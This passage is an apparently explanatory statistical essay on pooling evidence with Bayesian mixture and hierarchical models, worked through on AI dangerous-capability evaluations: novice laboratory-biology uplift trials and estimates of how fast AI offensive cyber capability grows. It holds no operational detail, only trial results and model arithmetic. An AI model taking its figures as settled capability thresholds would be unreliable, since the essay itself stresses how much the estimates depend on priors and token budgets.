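A mixture makes the choice between pooling and separation explicit. Neuenschwander and colleagues' *exchangeability-nonexchangeability model* gives each suite a probability $w_j$ of belonging with the others:

$$\log\frac{\theta_j}{1-\theta_j}=\delta_jM_{1j}+(1-\delta_j)M_{2j},\qquad \delta_j\sim\text{Bernoulli}(w_j).$$

If $\delta_j$ is 1, the suite's log-odds are $M_{1j}$, a draw from the common distribution, and the suite shares information with the others drawn from it. If $\delta_j$ is 0, they are $M_{2j}$, a draw from a separate weak prior, and the model analyses the suite alone. The model averages over both cases, so nobody has to decide beforehand which one applies.

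Schmidli and colleagues proposed a closely related method in 2014 for using past trials in a new one. As Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, describe it, the *robust mixture prior* combines an informative prior from past data with a weaker one:

$$p(\theta)=w\,p_{\text{past}}(\theta)+(1-w)\,p_{\text{weak}}(\theta).$$

After the new result $y$, the weight on the informative part becomes

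$$\tilde w=\frac{w\,p_{\text{past}}(y)}{w\,p_{\text{past}}(y)+(1-w)\,p_{\text{weak}}(y)},$$

where $p_{\text{past}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{weak}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the two priors gave to the result in advance. The part that predicted the result better gains weight.

In the invented example, suppose the analyst puts a weight of 0.8 on the common distribution, Beta(3, 7), and 0.2 on a uniform prior.

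| | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the result under Beta(3, 7) | 0.0042 | 0.195 |
| Probability under the uniform prior | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Weight on Beta(3, 7) after the result | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Estimate from Beta(3, 7) alone | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Estimate from the uniform prior alone | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Estimate from the mixture | 0.80 | 0.25 |

A result of 9 out of 10 is about 22 times more likely under the uniform prior than under the common distribution, Beta(3, 7), so the weight on the common distribution falls from 0.8 to 0.15. The estimate is then close to what the suite would give alone, and the probability that the true rate exceeds 75% is 69%, compared with 8% under ordinary pooling. A result of 2 out of 10 is more likely under the common distribution, which therefore gains weight. The estimate is 0.25 under either prior, but the extra weight narrows the interval.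 The estimate for a moderately high result, such as 6 out of 10, still moves some way towards the others, to 0.49.

This calculation treats the common distribution as known. If the analyst has to estimate it from the other four suites, the weight on it falls only to just over half, because four small suites provide little evidence about which results are typical.

The full model also improves on this simplified version by reducing a suite's influence on the common distribution as that suite becomes more likely to stand apart. The fifth suite would then inflate the estimated spread less, and the model could still share information among the remaining suites. The model handles pairs of unusual suites less well. If two suites both score high because they test the same rare skill, the model treats each as a separate exception and doesn't use either one's results to estimate the other. Adding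 a covariate or putting the two suites in their own group would make better use of that evidence.

### Are the weights just guesses?

The data did not determine the weight of 0.8 in advance, so an analyst could in principle choose a weight to get a convenient answer. Ordinary partial pooling also involves a choice of weight, because it is the same mixture with a weight of 1, which assumes that every suite belongs in the pool.

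For a single mixture, giving the weight its own prior to reflect uncertainty about it has the same effect as fixing the weight at that prior's mean. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2023) prove this in *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights*. A fixed weight of 0.8 therefore gives the same answer as any distribution with a mean of 0.8.

A prior on the weight does matter when several suites share one unknown weight. If that weight has a uniform prior, learning that one suite belongs with the others raises the probability that another suite also belongs from 1/2 to 2/3. Neuenschwander and colleagues recommend sharing an unknown weight only if the analyst has reason to think the suites are alike in this respect.

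The most useful reply to the objection is to try several weights. Neuenschwander and colleagues suggest that a short list from 0.9 to 0.1 is often enough. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* recommends 0.5 as the starting weight when little is known. Three of the invented results respond very differently:

| Weight on Beta(3, 7) | 0 of 5 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
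|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary pooling) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 0 (suite alone) | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

For a result of 9 out of 10, the weight hardly matters once the analyst allows a reasonable chance that the suite is different, since any weight from 0.1 to 0.9 gives an estimate between 0.77 and 0.83. Most of the change happens between weights of 1 and 0.9, and a weight of 0.99 still gives only 0.64. For 6 out of 10, the estimate changes more evenly with the weight, so the analyst should report the whole range of estimates.

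Some analysts choose the weight from the data. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes a method that gives the weak prior the smallest weight at which the new result no longer conflicts with the mixture. With a one-sided 5% limit for conflict, that weight would be about 0.25 for 9 out of 10 and zero for 2 out of 10. The rule prevents the analyst from adjusting the weight by hand, but the analyst still has to choose the conflict limit, and the method uses the same result twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it.

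A fixed set of alternative priors is easier to explain. In a demonstration for a clinical trial, the software package *bayprior* (2026) gives a vague prior a weight of 0.20 and compares the result with those from the experts' combined prior, an enthusiastic prior and a sceptical prior. Only the sceptical prior conflicts with the data, and only mildly. Someone evaluating an AI system could do the same, provided they write down the priors before seeing the scores.

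### The shape of the weak prior

A sensitivity analysis that varies only the weight can miss a more serious problem. Weru and colleagues found that the centre, spread and shape of the weak prior also strongly affected the results, and that the effect of the weight depended on the centre and spread. A very vague prior can increase the borrowing for a suite that stands apart, even though it seems the safest choice. This is an instance of *Lindley's paradox*. The vague prior spreads its probability over so many extreme values that it gives a low probability to almost any actual result, so most of the posterior weight goes to the informative prior even if that prior fits the suite poorly.

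Suppose the analyst replaces the uniform prior with a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100. Nearly all of this prior's probability lies on success rates extremely close to 0% or 100%, although it looks like a statement of complete ignorance. After 9 out of 10, the weight on Beta(3, 7) barely moves, from 0.80 to 0.79, and the estimate is 66%. The weight again gives little sign of the conflict, even though the model appears to include a safeguard. Weru and colleagues note that the uniform prior is a standard choice for success rates. Many analysts use a weak prior worth about one observation for measurements on an unbounded scale.

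A mixture can also leave the conflict unresolved, and a single estimate is then misleading. Neuenschwander and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a trial of a drug for a chronic inflammatory disease. Eight earlier trials had given a placebo to 179 patients. Because the trials differed, the hierarchical model counted these patients as only about 43 and summarised the trials as a Beta(11, 32) prior, with a mean response rate of 26%. The researchers gave this prior a weight of 0.75 and a uniform prior a weight of 0.25, then supposed that 4 of 6 new placebo patients responded. The weight on the earlier trials fell to 0.475, so the two priors had nearly equal weight.

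The resulting average was 47%, with an interval of 20% to 87%. But the posterior has two peaks, one near 30% for the earlier trials and one near 67% for the new patients. The average lies in the dip between them, so it describes neither group well. Weru and colleagues regard strongly separated peaks as a sign of unresolved conflict. An analyst who gets such a posterior should show both peaks and, if possible, collect more data. If six more patients responded at the same rate, the weight on the earlier trials would fall to 0.21.

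## Worked case: whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology

The invented examples were about how often an AI system succeeds by itself. In biology, evaluators often want to measure *uplift*, how much better people perform with an AI system than without one. The evidence on novices conflicts. In one study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without it. In the largest laboratory trial, which used many of the same AI systems, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the work.

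### The laboratory trial

The laboratory evidence comes from a trial by Active Site, a research non-profit, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

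The preregistered primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The table gives the number of people who succeeded, calculated from the published percentages. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| Task | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
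| Micropipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The completion rates for the core tasks were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. The one-sided P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

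This is weak evidence that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12% in a survey. At the low rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more finishers in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

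Other measures favoured AI. Participants with AI got further on average in all four tasks after micropipetting, and the probability of a positive effect ranged from 81% to 96%. They also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture success rate was significantly higher with AI (80% against 63%, P = 0.025), but Hong and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran.

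### How one trial gives both 0.79 and 1.32

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model to the results of all five tasks. In outline, it predicts whether person $i$ completes task $t$ from

$$\log\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}}=\alpha_t+s_i+\beta_t x_i,\qquad \beta_t\sim\text{Normal}(\bar\beta,\tau^2),$$

where $\alpha_t$ reflects how easy the task is, $s_i$ is the person's skill, and $x_i$ is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the rest. The model partially pools the effects of AI, $\beta_t$, across tasks. It estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing the core tasks, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the ratio exceeds 1. With uniform priors and only the nine finishers as data, that probability would be a little over one in three.

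The first ratio is based on the number of people who succeeded at all three core tasks, and the second on a prediction of that number from the success rates on every task. They differ because of who succeeded at which tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and cloning had completed all three. More people produced virus with AI (14) than without it (9), but only 4 of the 14 (29%) also succeeded at cloning, compared with 5 of the 9 (56%). Multiplying the virus production ratio of 1.54 by the ratio of those two percentages, before rounding, gives 0.79.

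The model assumes that skill varies in the same way in both groups, so it attributes this difference in overlap to chance. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production in both groups, the ratio would be 1.54 × 0.85, or 1.30, close to the model's estimate of 1.32. Chance is a plausible explanation, since it would produce a gap at least as large as 4 of 14 against 5 of 9 about 38% of the time. But AI may have helped weaker participants complete virus production and not cloning. In that case the smaller overlap would be a real effect, and the model's estimate would be too high.

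### What five tasks reveal about a sixth

Hong and colleagues also used the model to predict the effect of AI on an unobserved task of the same kind. The estimated risk ratio was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it exceeds 1. They conclude that effects above about 2.6 are unlikely. (The upper limit for the primary outcome is also 2.62, but this is a coincidence.)

A prediction for a new task depends on how much the effect of AI varies between tasks, and five tasks provide little information about that. In cross-validation, including each participant's skill improved the predictive score by about 54 points, which is strong evidence for including it. Partial pooling across tasks improved the score by only 1.8 points over separate task effects. Analysts usually regard differences below about 4 points as negligible, so the data hardly distinguish pooling from separate analysis.

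A simpler calculation shows how much the upper limit depends on the spread. The odds ratios for the five tasks, in the order of the table, are 1.30, 1.79, 0.82, 1.65 and 1.65. Odds ratios are better for pooling here than risk ratios, because 78% of people succeeded at micropipetting without AI and no risk ratio for that task could exceed 1.29. The heterogeneity statistic $Q$ is 2.3, below the 4 expected from noise alone, so the effect may be the same for every task. But a standard 95% interval for the spread $\tau$ runs from zero to about 0.8 in log-odds. The next table gives predictions for a new task that 15% of novices complete without AI.

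| Assumed spread between tasks | 95% range for the odds ratio | 95% range for the risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 to 2.0 | 0.97 to 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 to 2.9 | 0.69 to 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 to 8.1 | 0.27 to 3.9 |

The true ranges are somewhat wider, because this calculation treats the tasks as independent even though the same people attempted all five. The data are compatible with every row, so the prior for the spread largely determines whether the upper limit is nearer 2 or 4. Hong and colleagues describe their priors only as weakly informative. The four model structures they compared gave similar pooled estimates, but that comparison does not test the scale of the priors. A reader who wants to rely on the 2.6 limit should refit the model with several priors for the spread, using the public code.

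The trial provides stronger evidence against very large effects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat trial found fivefold uplift. Even the widest interval in the table stays below a ratio of 5 for this kind of task.

All these predictions assume that the new task is exchangeable with the five in the trial. Active Site chose those five to represent one workflow, and they range from a warm-up exercise to tasks that more than 80% of participants failed. Participants chose which tasks to attempt, and some tasks became available later than others, so differences between the task effects may partly reflect timing and who attempted each task.

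### What post hoc means for the estimate

Hong and colleagues registered their statistical plan before they learned who had been in which group. The plan did not include the hierarchical model, which they added because low completion rates had weakened the planned tests.

Choosing a method after seeing the results gives analysts more chances to get a favourable answer. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by using cross-validation to choose among their four models based on predictive accuracy, whether or not a model showed uplift. Cross-validation cannot correct for other choices, such as whether to run a pooled analysis or include the two tasks outside the core. The 0.79 should therefore remain the trial's main result. The 1.32 is most useful as a prior for the next trial, widened to allow for newer AI systems.

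### The computer-based study and developers' trials

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that required no laboratory work. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores.

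The study had few participants for the number of problems. Ten people without a scientific background worked through the written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one task each under one condition. Although each of the ten people answered repeatedly, there were too few of them to learn much about how uplift varies from person to person.

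The meaning of the overall figure, 4.16, also needs checking before anyone pools it. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold improvement on one benchmark as the most extreme case, and a plain average over all eight benchmarks should be lower than the highest result. The overall figure may be an odds ratio, or the two conditions may have had different mixes of questions. If it is an odds ratio and 25% of answers were correct without AI, accuracy with AI would be 58%, or 2.3 times as high.

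Developers have run their own trials, which usually score written plans. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's novice trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that this finding contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They add that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a study with five people in each group would have a 95% interval extending 29 points either side of the estimated difference between the groups.

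*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger developer study, from Amazon. People with limited scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts rated each plan without knowing which group had written it. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

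Gupta and colleagues estimated separately how much AI helps people write a plan and how much it helps them revise one. To estimate the effect on revision, they had the same people write plans without AI on the first day and revise them with AI on the second. No group revised its plans without AI, so the estimate includes any improvement that came from the extra day of work. An analyst who pools uplift in writing plans should therefore leave out the revision estimate.

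Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without AI systems from 2023.

| Study | Participants | AI systems | What the study scored | Result compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, up to 156 hours each | mid-2025, safety filters off | laboratory tasks completed | 0.79 times as likely to finish the core tasks (0.24 to 2.62) |
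| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, up to 13 hours per task | mostly mid-2025, safeguards on | answers to biology problems | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | people with some college science, one or two days | pre-release system | expert ratings of written plans | no confirmed material uplift in biology |
| RAND | 15 teams | 2023 | viability of written plans | no significant difference (P = 0.64) |
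| Anthropic | novices | Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 | plans for acquiring weapons | notable uplift |

### Are the studies exchangeable?

An assessor would expect the studies' results to differ after reading only the descriptions in this table. Someone can answer a question correctly by copying an AI system's answer, but keeping cells alive in a dish also requires handling them well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, infers from the first two studies that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The difference in what the studies measured is probably an important reason for the gap, but the studies also differ in other ways.

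Participants differed in background and experience with AI. Most of Active Site's participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, whereas some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had worked on evaluating AI systems. Skill in using AI matters, because AI systems working alone often outscored the novices they were assisting. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although heavier use of AI did not predict success at cell culture. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors stresses that such trials measure the combination of an AI system's capability and people's ability to use it.

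The comparison groups had different amounts of time. Active Site's internet group had eight weeks to catch up, and an earlier cut-off would probably have given a higher ratio for cell culture, where the AI group finished sooner. The success rate without AI also limits how high the risk ratio can go. For cell culture that rate was 55%, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.81, let alone reached 4.16.

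The two studies used similar AI systems, so the systems explain little of the gap, but they limit what the results imply about later systems. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND analysed transcripts and notebooks from the trial. The molecular cloning task began with choosing materials and a method, which required no laboratory skill. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and that 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%.

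Some of the apparent difficulty of laboratory work therefore came from bad advice on a computer-based step. Rodriguez and colleagues report that AI systems from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. These counts cover only the AI group, so we cannot use them to calculate a corrected uplift ratio. The people who chose wrongly might have failed at the hands-on work even if they had chosen correctly.

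### What pooling would hide and what a covariate could support

If an analyst ignores these differences and combines the trial's 1.42 with the computer-based 4.16, weighting the logarithm of each ratio by its precision, the pooled ratio is 2.8, with an interval of 1.9 to 4.1. This estimate looks more precise than either study's, but it lies above the laboratory trial's entire interval and well below the computer-based estimate. Replacing 1.42 with the trial's primary outcome of 0.79 raises the pooled ratio to 3.3, even though the laboratory result is lower. The primary outcome is less precise, so the computer-based study gets more weight.

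A better model includes the type of outcome as a covariate. If $R_i$ is the uplift ratio in study $i$, then

$$\log R_i=\mu+\gamma c_i+\omega z_i,\qquad z_i\sim\text{Normal}(0,1),$$

where $c_i$ is 0 for laboratory work and 1 for computer-based tasks, and $\omega$ is the remaining spread between studies. The results then need only be conditionally exchangeable within each type of outcome. Written plans would need a third category, and the analyst would have to convert expert ratings to a compatible scale or model them separately.

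With one large study of each type, the estimated effect of the outcome is the ratio of the two results. Computer-based uplift is estimated to be 2.9 times as large as laboratory uplift, with an interval of 1.3 to 6.5 if studies of the same type do not otherwise differ. If $\omega$ is 0.5, the interval widens to between 0.6 and 14, so we can no longer conclude that computer-based uplift is larger. Two studies are too few to estimate $\omega$, and $\gamma$ also includes the effects of differences in participants, time allowed and starting rates.

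The model can still roughly predict the result of another laboratory trial. With $\omega$ at 0.5, the true uplift ratio in a new trial of similar AI systems would have a 95% range of about 0.3 to 6.5. The range is wide because both the existing trial and the new one may differ from the average for laboratory work. The computer-based study barely affects this range, because the model cannot reliably convert one kind of uplift into the other.

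Estimating that conversion requires studies that measure both outcomes for the same AI systems, ideally with the same participants. If the same people used the same AI systems for both computer-based questions and laboratory tasks, differences in background or AI system could not explain a gap between the two results. Several such trials over time could also show whether laboratory uplift rises with computer-based scores. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier AI systems while it ran. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers can use for every release.

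## Worked case: how fast cyber capability is growing

Every source that has tracked AI systems' skill at cyberattacks over several years has found rapid growth, but the estimates of its speed differ by a factor of two. Each estimate is a doubling time, the number of months it takes for the best systems' time horizon to double. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take human experts, as in METR's work on software tasks.

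### The published doubling times

AISI estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, found 9.8 months for systems released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024 (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 452*). In 2025 Sean Peters, a software engineer, estimated about 5 months.

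| Estimate | Period | Success level | Doubling time (months) | Doublings per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, first | to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| AISI, second | late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 | 2.6 | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, long | 2019 to early 2026 | 50% | 9.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, recent | 2024 to early 2026 | 50% | 5.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 times |
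| Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 | 2.4 | 5.3 times |

The average of the five doubling times is 6.6 months, while the average of the five yearly rates corresponds to a doubling time of 6.1 months. It is better to average the rates. If a horizon doubles once in one year and three times in the next, it has doubled every 6 months overall, but averaging the two doubling times, 12 months and 4 months, gives 8 months.

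Neither average is a good estimate here because the five figures are not separate measurements. AISI's second estimate replaces its first, so including both gives weight to a figure the institute has revised. Lyptus's two figures overlap because both include the systems released since 2024. Together they imply that horizons doubled only about every 15 months before 2024, so the 9.8-month figure averages a slow period and a fast one.

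Lyptus also extended Peters's work. Peters explains on a Manifund grant page, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, that the funding led to the formation of Lyptus and its cyber study. Lyptus's seven benchmarks include all five that Peters used. An analyst should therefore drop Peters's estimate or enter the shared results only once.

That leaves AISI's estimate of 4.7 months and Lyptus's of 5.7. Both still use METR's method and some of the same AI systems, and the person who funded Peters's grant worked at METR. AISI calculates from METR's results that horizons on software tasks doubled every 4.2 months, which supports these estimates with a different set of tasks. But if the time a task takes humans is a misleading measure of its difficulty for AI systems, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

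The difference in success levels matters less than it seems to. If log-odds fall by $\beta$ for each doubling of task length, then

$$\log_2 H_{50}-\log_2 H_{80}=\frac{\log 4}{\beta},$$

where $H_{50}$ and $H_{80}$ are a system's 50% and 80% horizons. If $\beta$ is the same for every system, the gap is constant and both horizons double at the same rate. AISI's first estimate fits this, since it was 8 months at both levels.

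Sources can also agree on growth but disagree badly about levels. Peters found that the best systems of mid-2025 succeeded half the time on 6-minute tasks. At a doubling every 5 months, that 6-minute horizon would have grown to about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Lyptus estimated roughly three hours. Lyptus had better estimates of human time, with help from ten security professionals, and gave the systems more room to work. Any factor that multiplies every horizon equally changes the level but not the doubling time.

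### How the token budget moves the horizon

OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours in Lyptus's tests with two million tokens per task. With ten million tokens, the horizon was 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The increase is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus estimated. Two testers' estimates for the same system could therefore differ by the equivalent of ten months of progress because one tester allowed five times as many tokens.

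Extra tokens may not explain the whole increase. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus report, notes that the larger budget applied only to tasks the system had failed. Those tasks got a second attempt as well as more tokens. If the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, a second independent attempt at each failed task would raise the horizon from 3.1 to 7.5 hours with no extra tokens. If attempts at the same task instead had a correlation of 1/2, the horizon would rise to 5.0 hours.

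AISI's later *More compute, more capability* avoids this problem by estimating horizons from runs with large budgets, using success rates that account for how many tokens each success needed. For the most capable systems, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For another recent system, the 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

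| Source | Change in budget | Change in horizon | Horizon doublings per budget doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 to 10 million | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 0.76 |
| AISI, most capable systems | 2.5 to 50 million | 2 to 14 hours | 0.65 |
| AISI, one recent system | 2.5 to 50 million | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 0.60 |

The two sources have similar values in the last column, although Lyptus's would be about 0.5 if second attempts alone had raised the horizon to 5.0 hours.

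AISI found that the tokens needed to complete a task grow roughly in proportion to the time a human takes, or a little more slowly, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no system completed The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, also from AISI, reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only with between 10 and 50 million tokens. On the simulated network attacks, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau.

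The token budget also affects the doubling time, because newer systems make better use of extra tokens. For systems released over the preceding year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the smaller budget were still 4.7 months, it would be 2.9 months at the larger one. Each figure describes progress at a particular budget, so neither is the single true rate.

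Changing budgets over time would distort the trend further. If a tester doubled the token budget every year, this would add 0.65 doublings a year to growth (using the figure from the table) and shorten the apparent doubling time from 5.7 months to 4.4. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations of AI systems at matched budgets, across a wide range of budgets.

### When a system solves the longest tasks

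AISI bases its estimates on a suite whose longest task takes a human expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on them. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 also solved all six on every attempt, though one of them only after AISI removed the token limit.

This reveals little about the upper end. If we treat the six tasks as ten hours long and again assume that the odds of success halve with each doubling of length, a system with an 80% horizon of $H$ hours has odds of $4H/10$ on each task.

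| Assumed 80% horizon | Success rate on a 10-hour task | Probability of solving all six |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 50% | 0.02 |
| 5 hours | 67% | 0.09 |
| 10 hours | 80% | 0.26 |
| 40 hours | 94% | 0.70 |
| 160 hours | 98% | 0.91 |
| 640 hours | 99.6% | 0.98 |

The result is strong evidence against a horizon of 2.5 hours, but it hardly distinguishes a week of expert work from four months. In a Bayesian analysis, the prior determines the upper end of the interval. Repeating the six tasks wouldn't help much, since the uncertainty is about longer tasks that the suite does not contain.

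The calculation also relies on task length as a guide to difficulty. AISI reported that an earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded in only 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, even with up to 50 million tokens. AISI grades those tasks by the expertise they require, and some are evidently harder for AI systems than longer tasks are. AISI later gave a horizon of roughly 2 hours for the most capable systems at 2.5 million tokens. If that figure described Mythos Preview, the assumptions in the table would give six out of six a probability below 1%. Either length is a poor guide to difficulty here, or the 2 hours describes the fitted trend and the strongest system lies well above it.

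Both high-budget horizons are extrapolations. AISI's 14-hour horizon is longer than its longest task, and Lyptus's 10.5-hour horizon is longer than the longest task in its benchmarks, which takes 6.8 hours. AISI keeps the 2.5-million limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes systems comparable but understates what they can do.

Harder tests have solved the problem only briefly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones. It took five months to design and build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and was solved the first time AISI used it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs,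 GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A set-up error had made the test easier by giving the systems more initial access than AISI intended. An item response model would place the test's difficulty between the older system's ability and the newer ones', but could not determine how far apart those abilities are.

Combining many benchmarks helps because a system rarely reaches the ceiling on all of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put about fifteen cyber benchmarks on one scale and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, a seven-month lead would mean a time horizon almost three times as long as expected. This conversion assumes that equal steps on Epoch's scale multiply the time horizon by the same factor,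 which nobody has established.

### A joint model

A joint model should predict the outcome of each attempt instead of averaging published doubling times. It can then treat a perfect score as a lower bound on a system's horizon. For system $s$ attempting task $i$ from suite $j$ in a test by source $r$, one version is

$$\log\frac{p_{sijr}}{1-p_{sijr}}=\beta\big[h_s+(b+c\,d_s)\,x-\log_2T_i+u_j+a_r\big]+e_i,$$

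$$h_s=h_0+g\,d_s+\omega z_s,\qquad z_s\sim\text{Normal}(0,1).$$

Here $h_s$ is the base-2 logarithm of the system's 50% horizon with 2.5 million tokens, $d_s$ is the system's release date in years, $T_i$ is the human time for the task, and $x$ is the number of budget doublings above 2.5 million tokens. The terms $u_j$, $a_r$ and $e_i$ allow for differences between suites, sources and tasks. The main quantity of interest is $g$, the number of horizon doublings per year at 2.5 million tokens. At other budgets the growth rate is $g+cx$, so a positive $c$ gives the steeper trend that AISI found with 50 million tokens.

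| Quantity | What the data can establish |
|---|---|
| Effect of the budget, $b$ | estimable, since both sources tested systems at more than one budget |
| Change in that effect over time, $c$ | estimable only from AISI's tests of several generations |
| Growth to early 2026, $g$ | estimable within each source |
| Combined suite and source effect, $u_j+a_r$ | difference between AISI and Lyptus estimable, since both tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex |
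| Suite and source effects separately | from the prior, since neither source ran the other's suite |
| Horizon of Mythos Preview, $h_s$ | lower bound from the data, upper end from the prior |
| Decline in success beyond 12 hours | from the prior |
| Errors common to all human times | from the prior |

Errors in human time can bias estimates of growth as well as levels. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates made every task seem twice as long as it really was, the suite term would absorb the error. But if they exaggerated long tasks more than short ones, so that a true doubling in length appeared as 1.2 doublings, the estimate of $g$ would be 20% too high.

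Comparisons within a source avoid many of these problems because its suite and source effects cancel. For example, three sources estimated how far open-weight systems, which anyone can download, lag behind the frontier. Lyptus estimated 5.7 months, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found 4 to 7 months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found 6 to 7 months on Epoch's scale. The sources tested different open-weight systems, so some of this agreement may be luck.

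An outside analyst could fit the full model only to Lyptus's results, which are public. AISI's tasks are private, so the analyst would have to use a summary of its results, and AISI has not published a standard error for its estimate of 4.7 months. It reports that leaving out any one system gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range shows how much the estimate depends on single systems, but it does not include the uncertainty from having so few long tasks.

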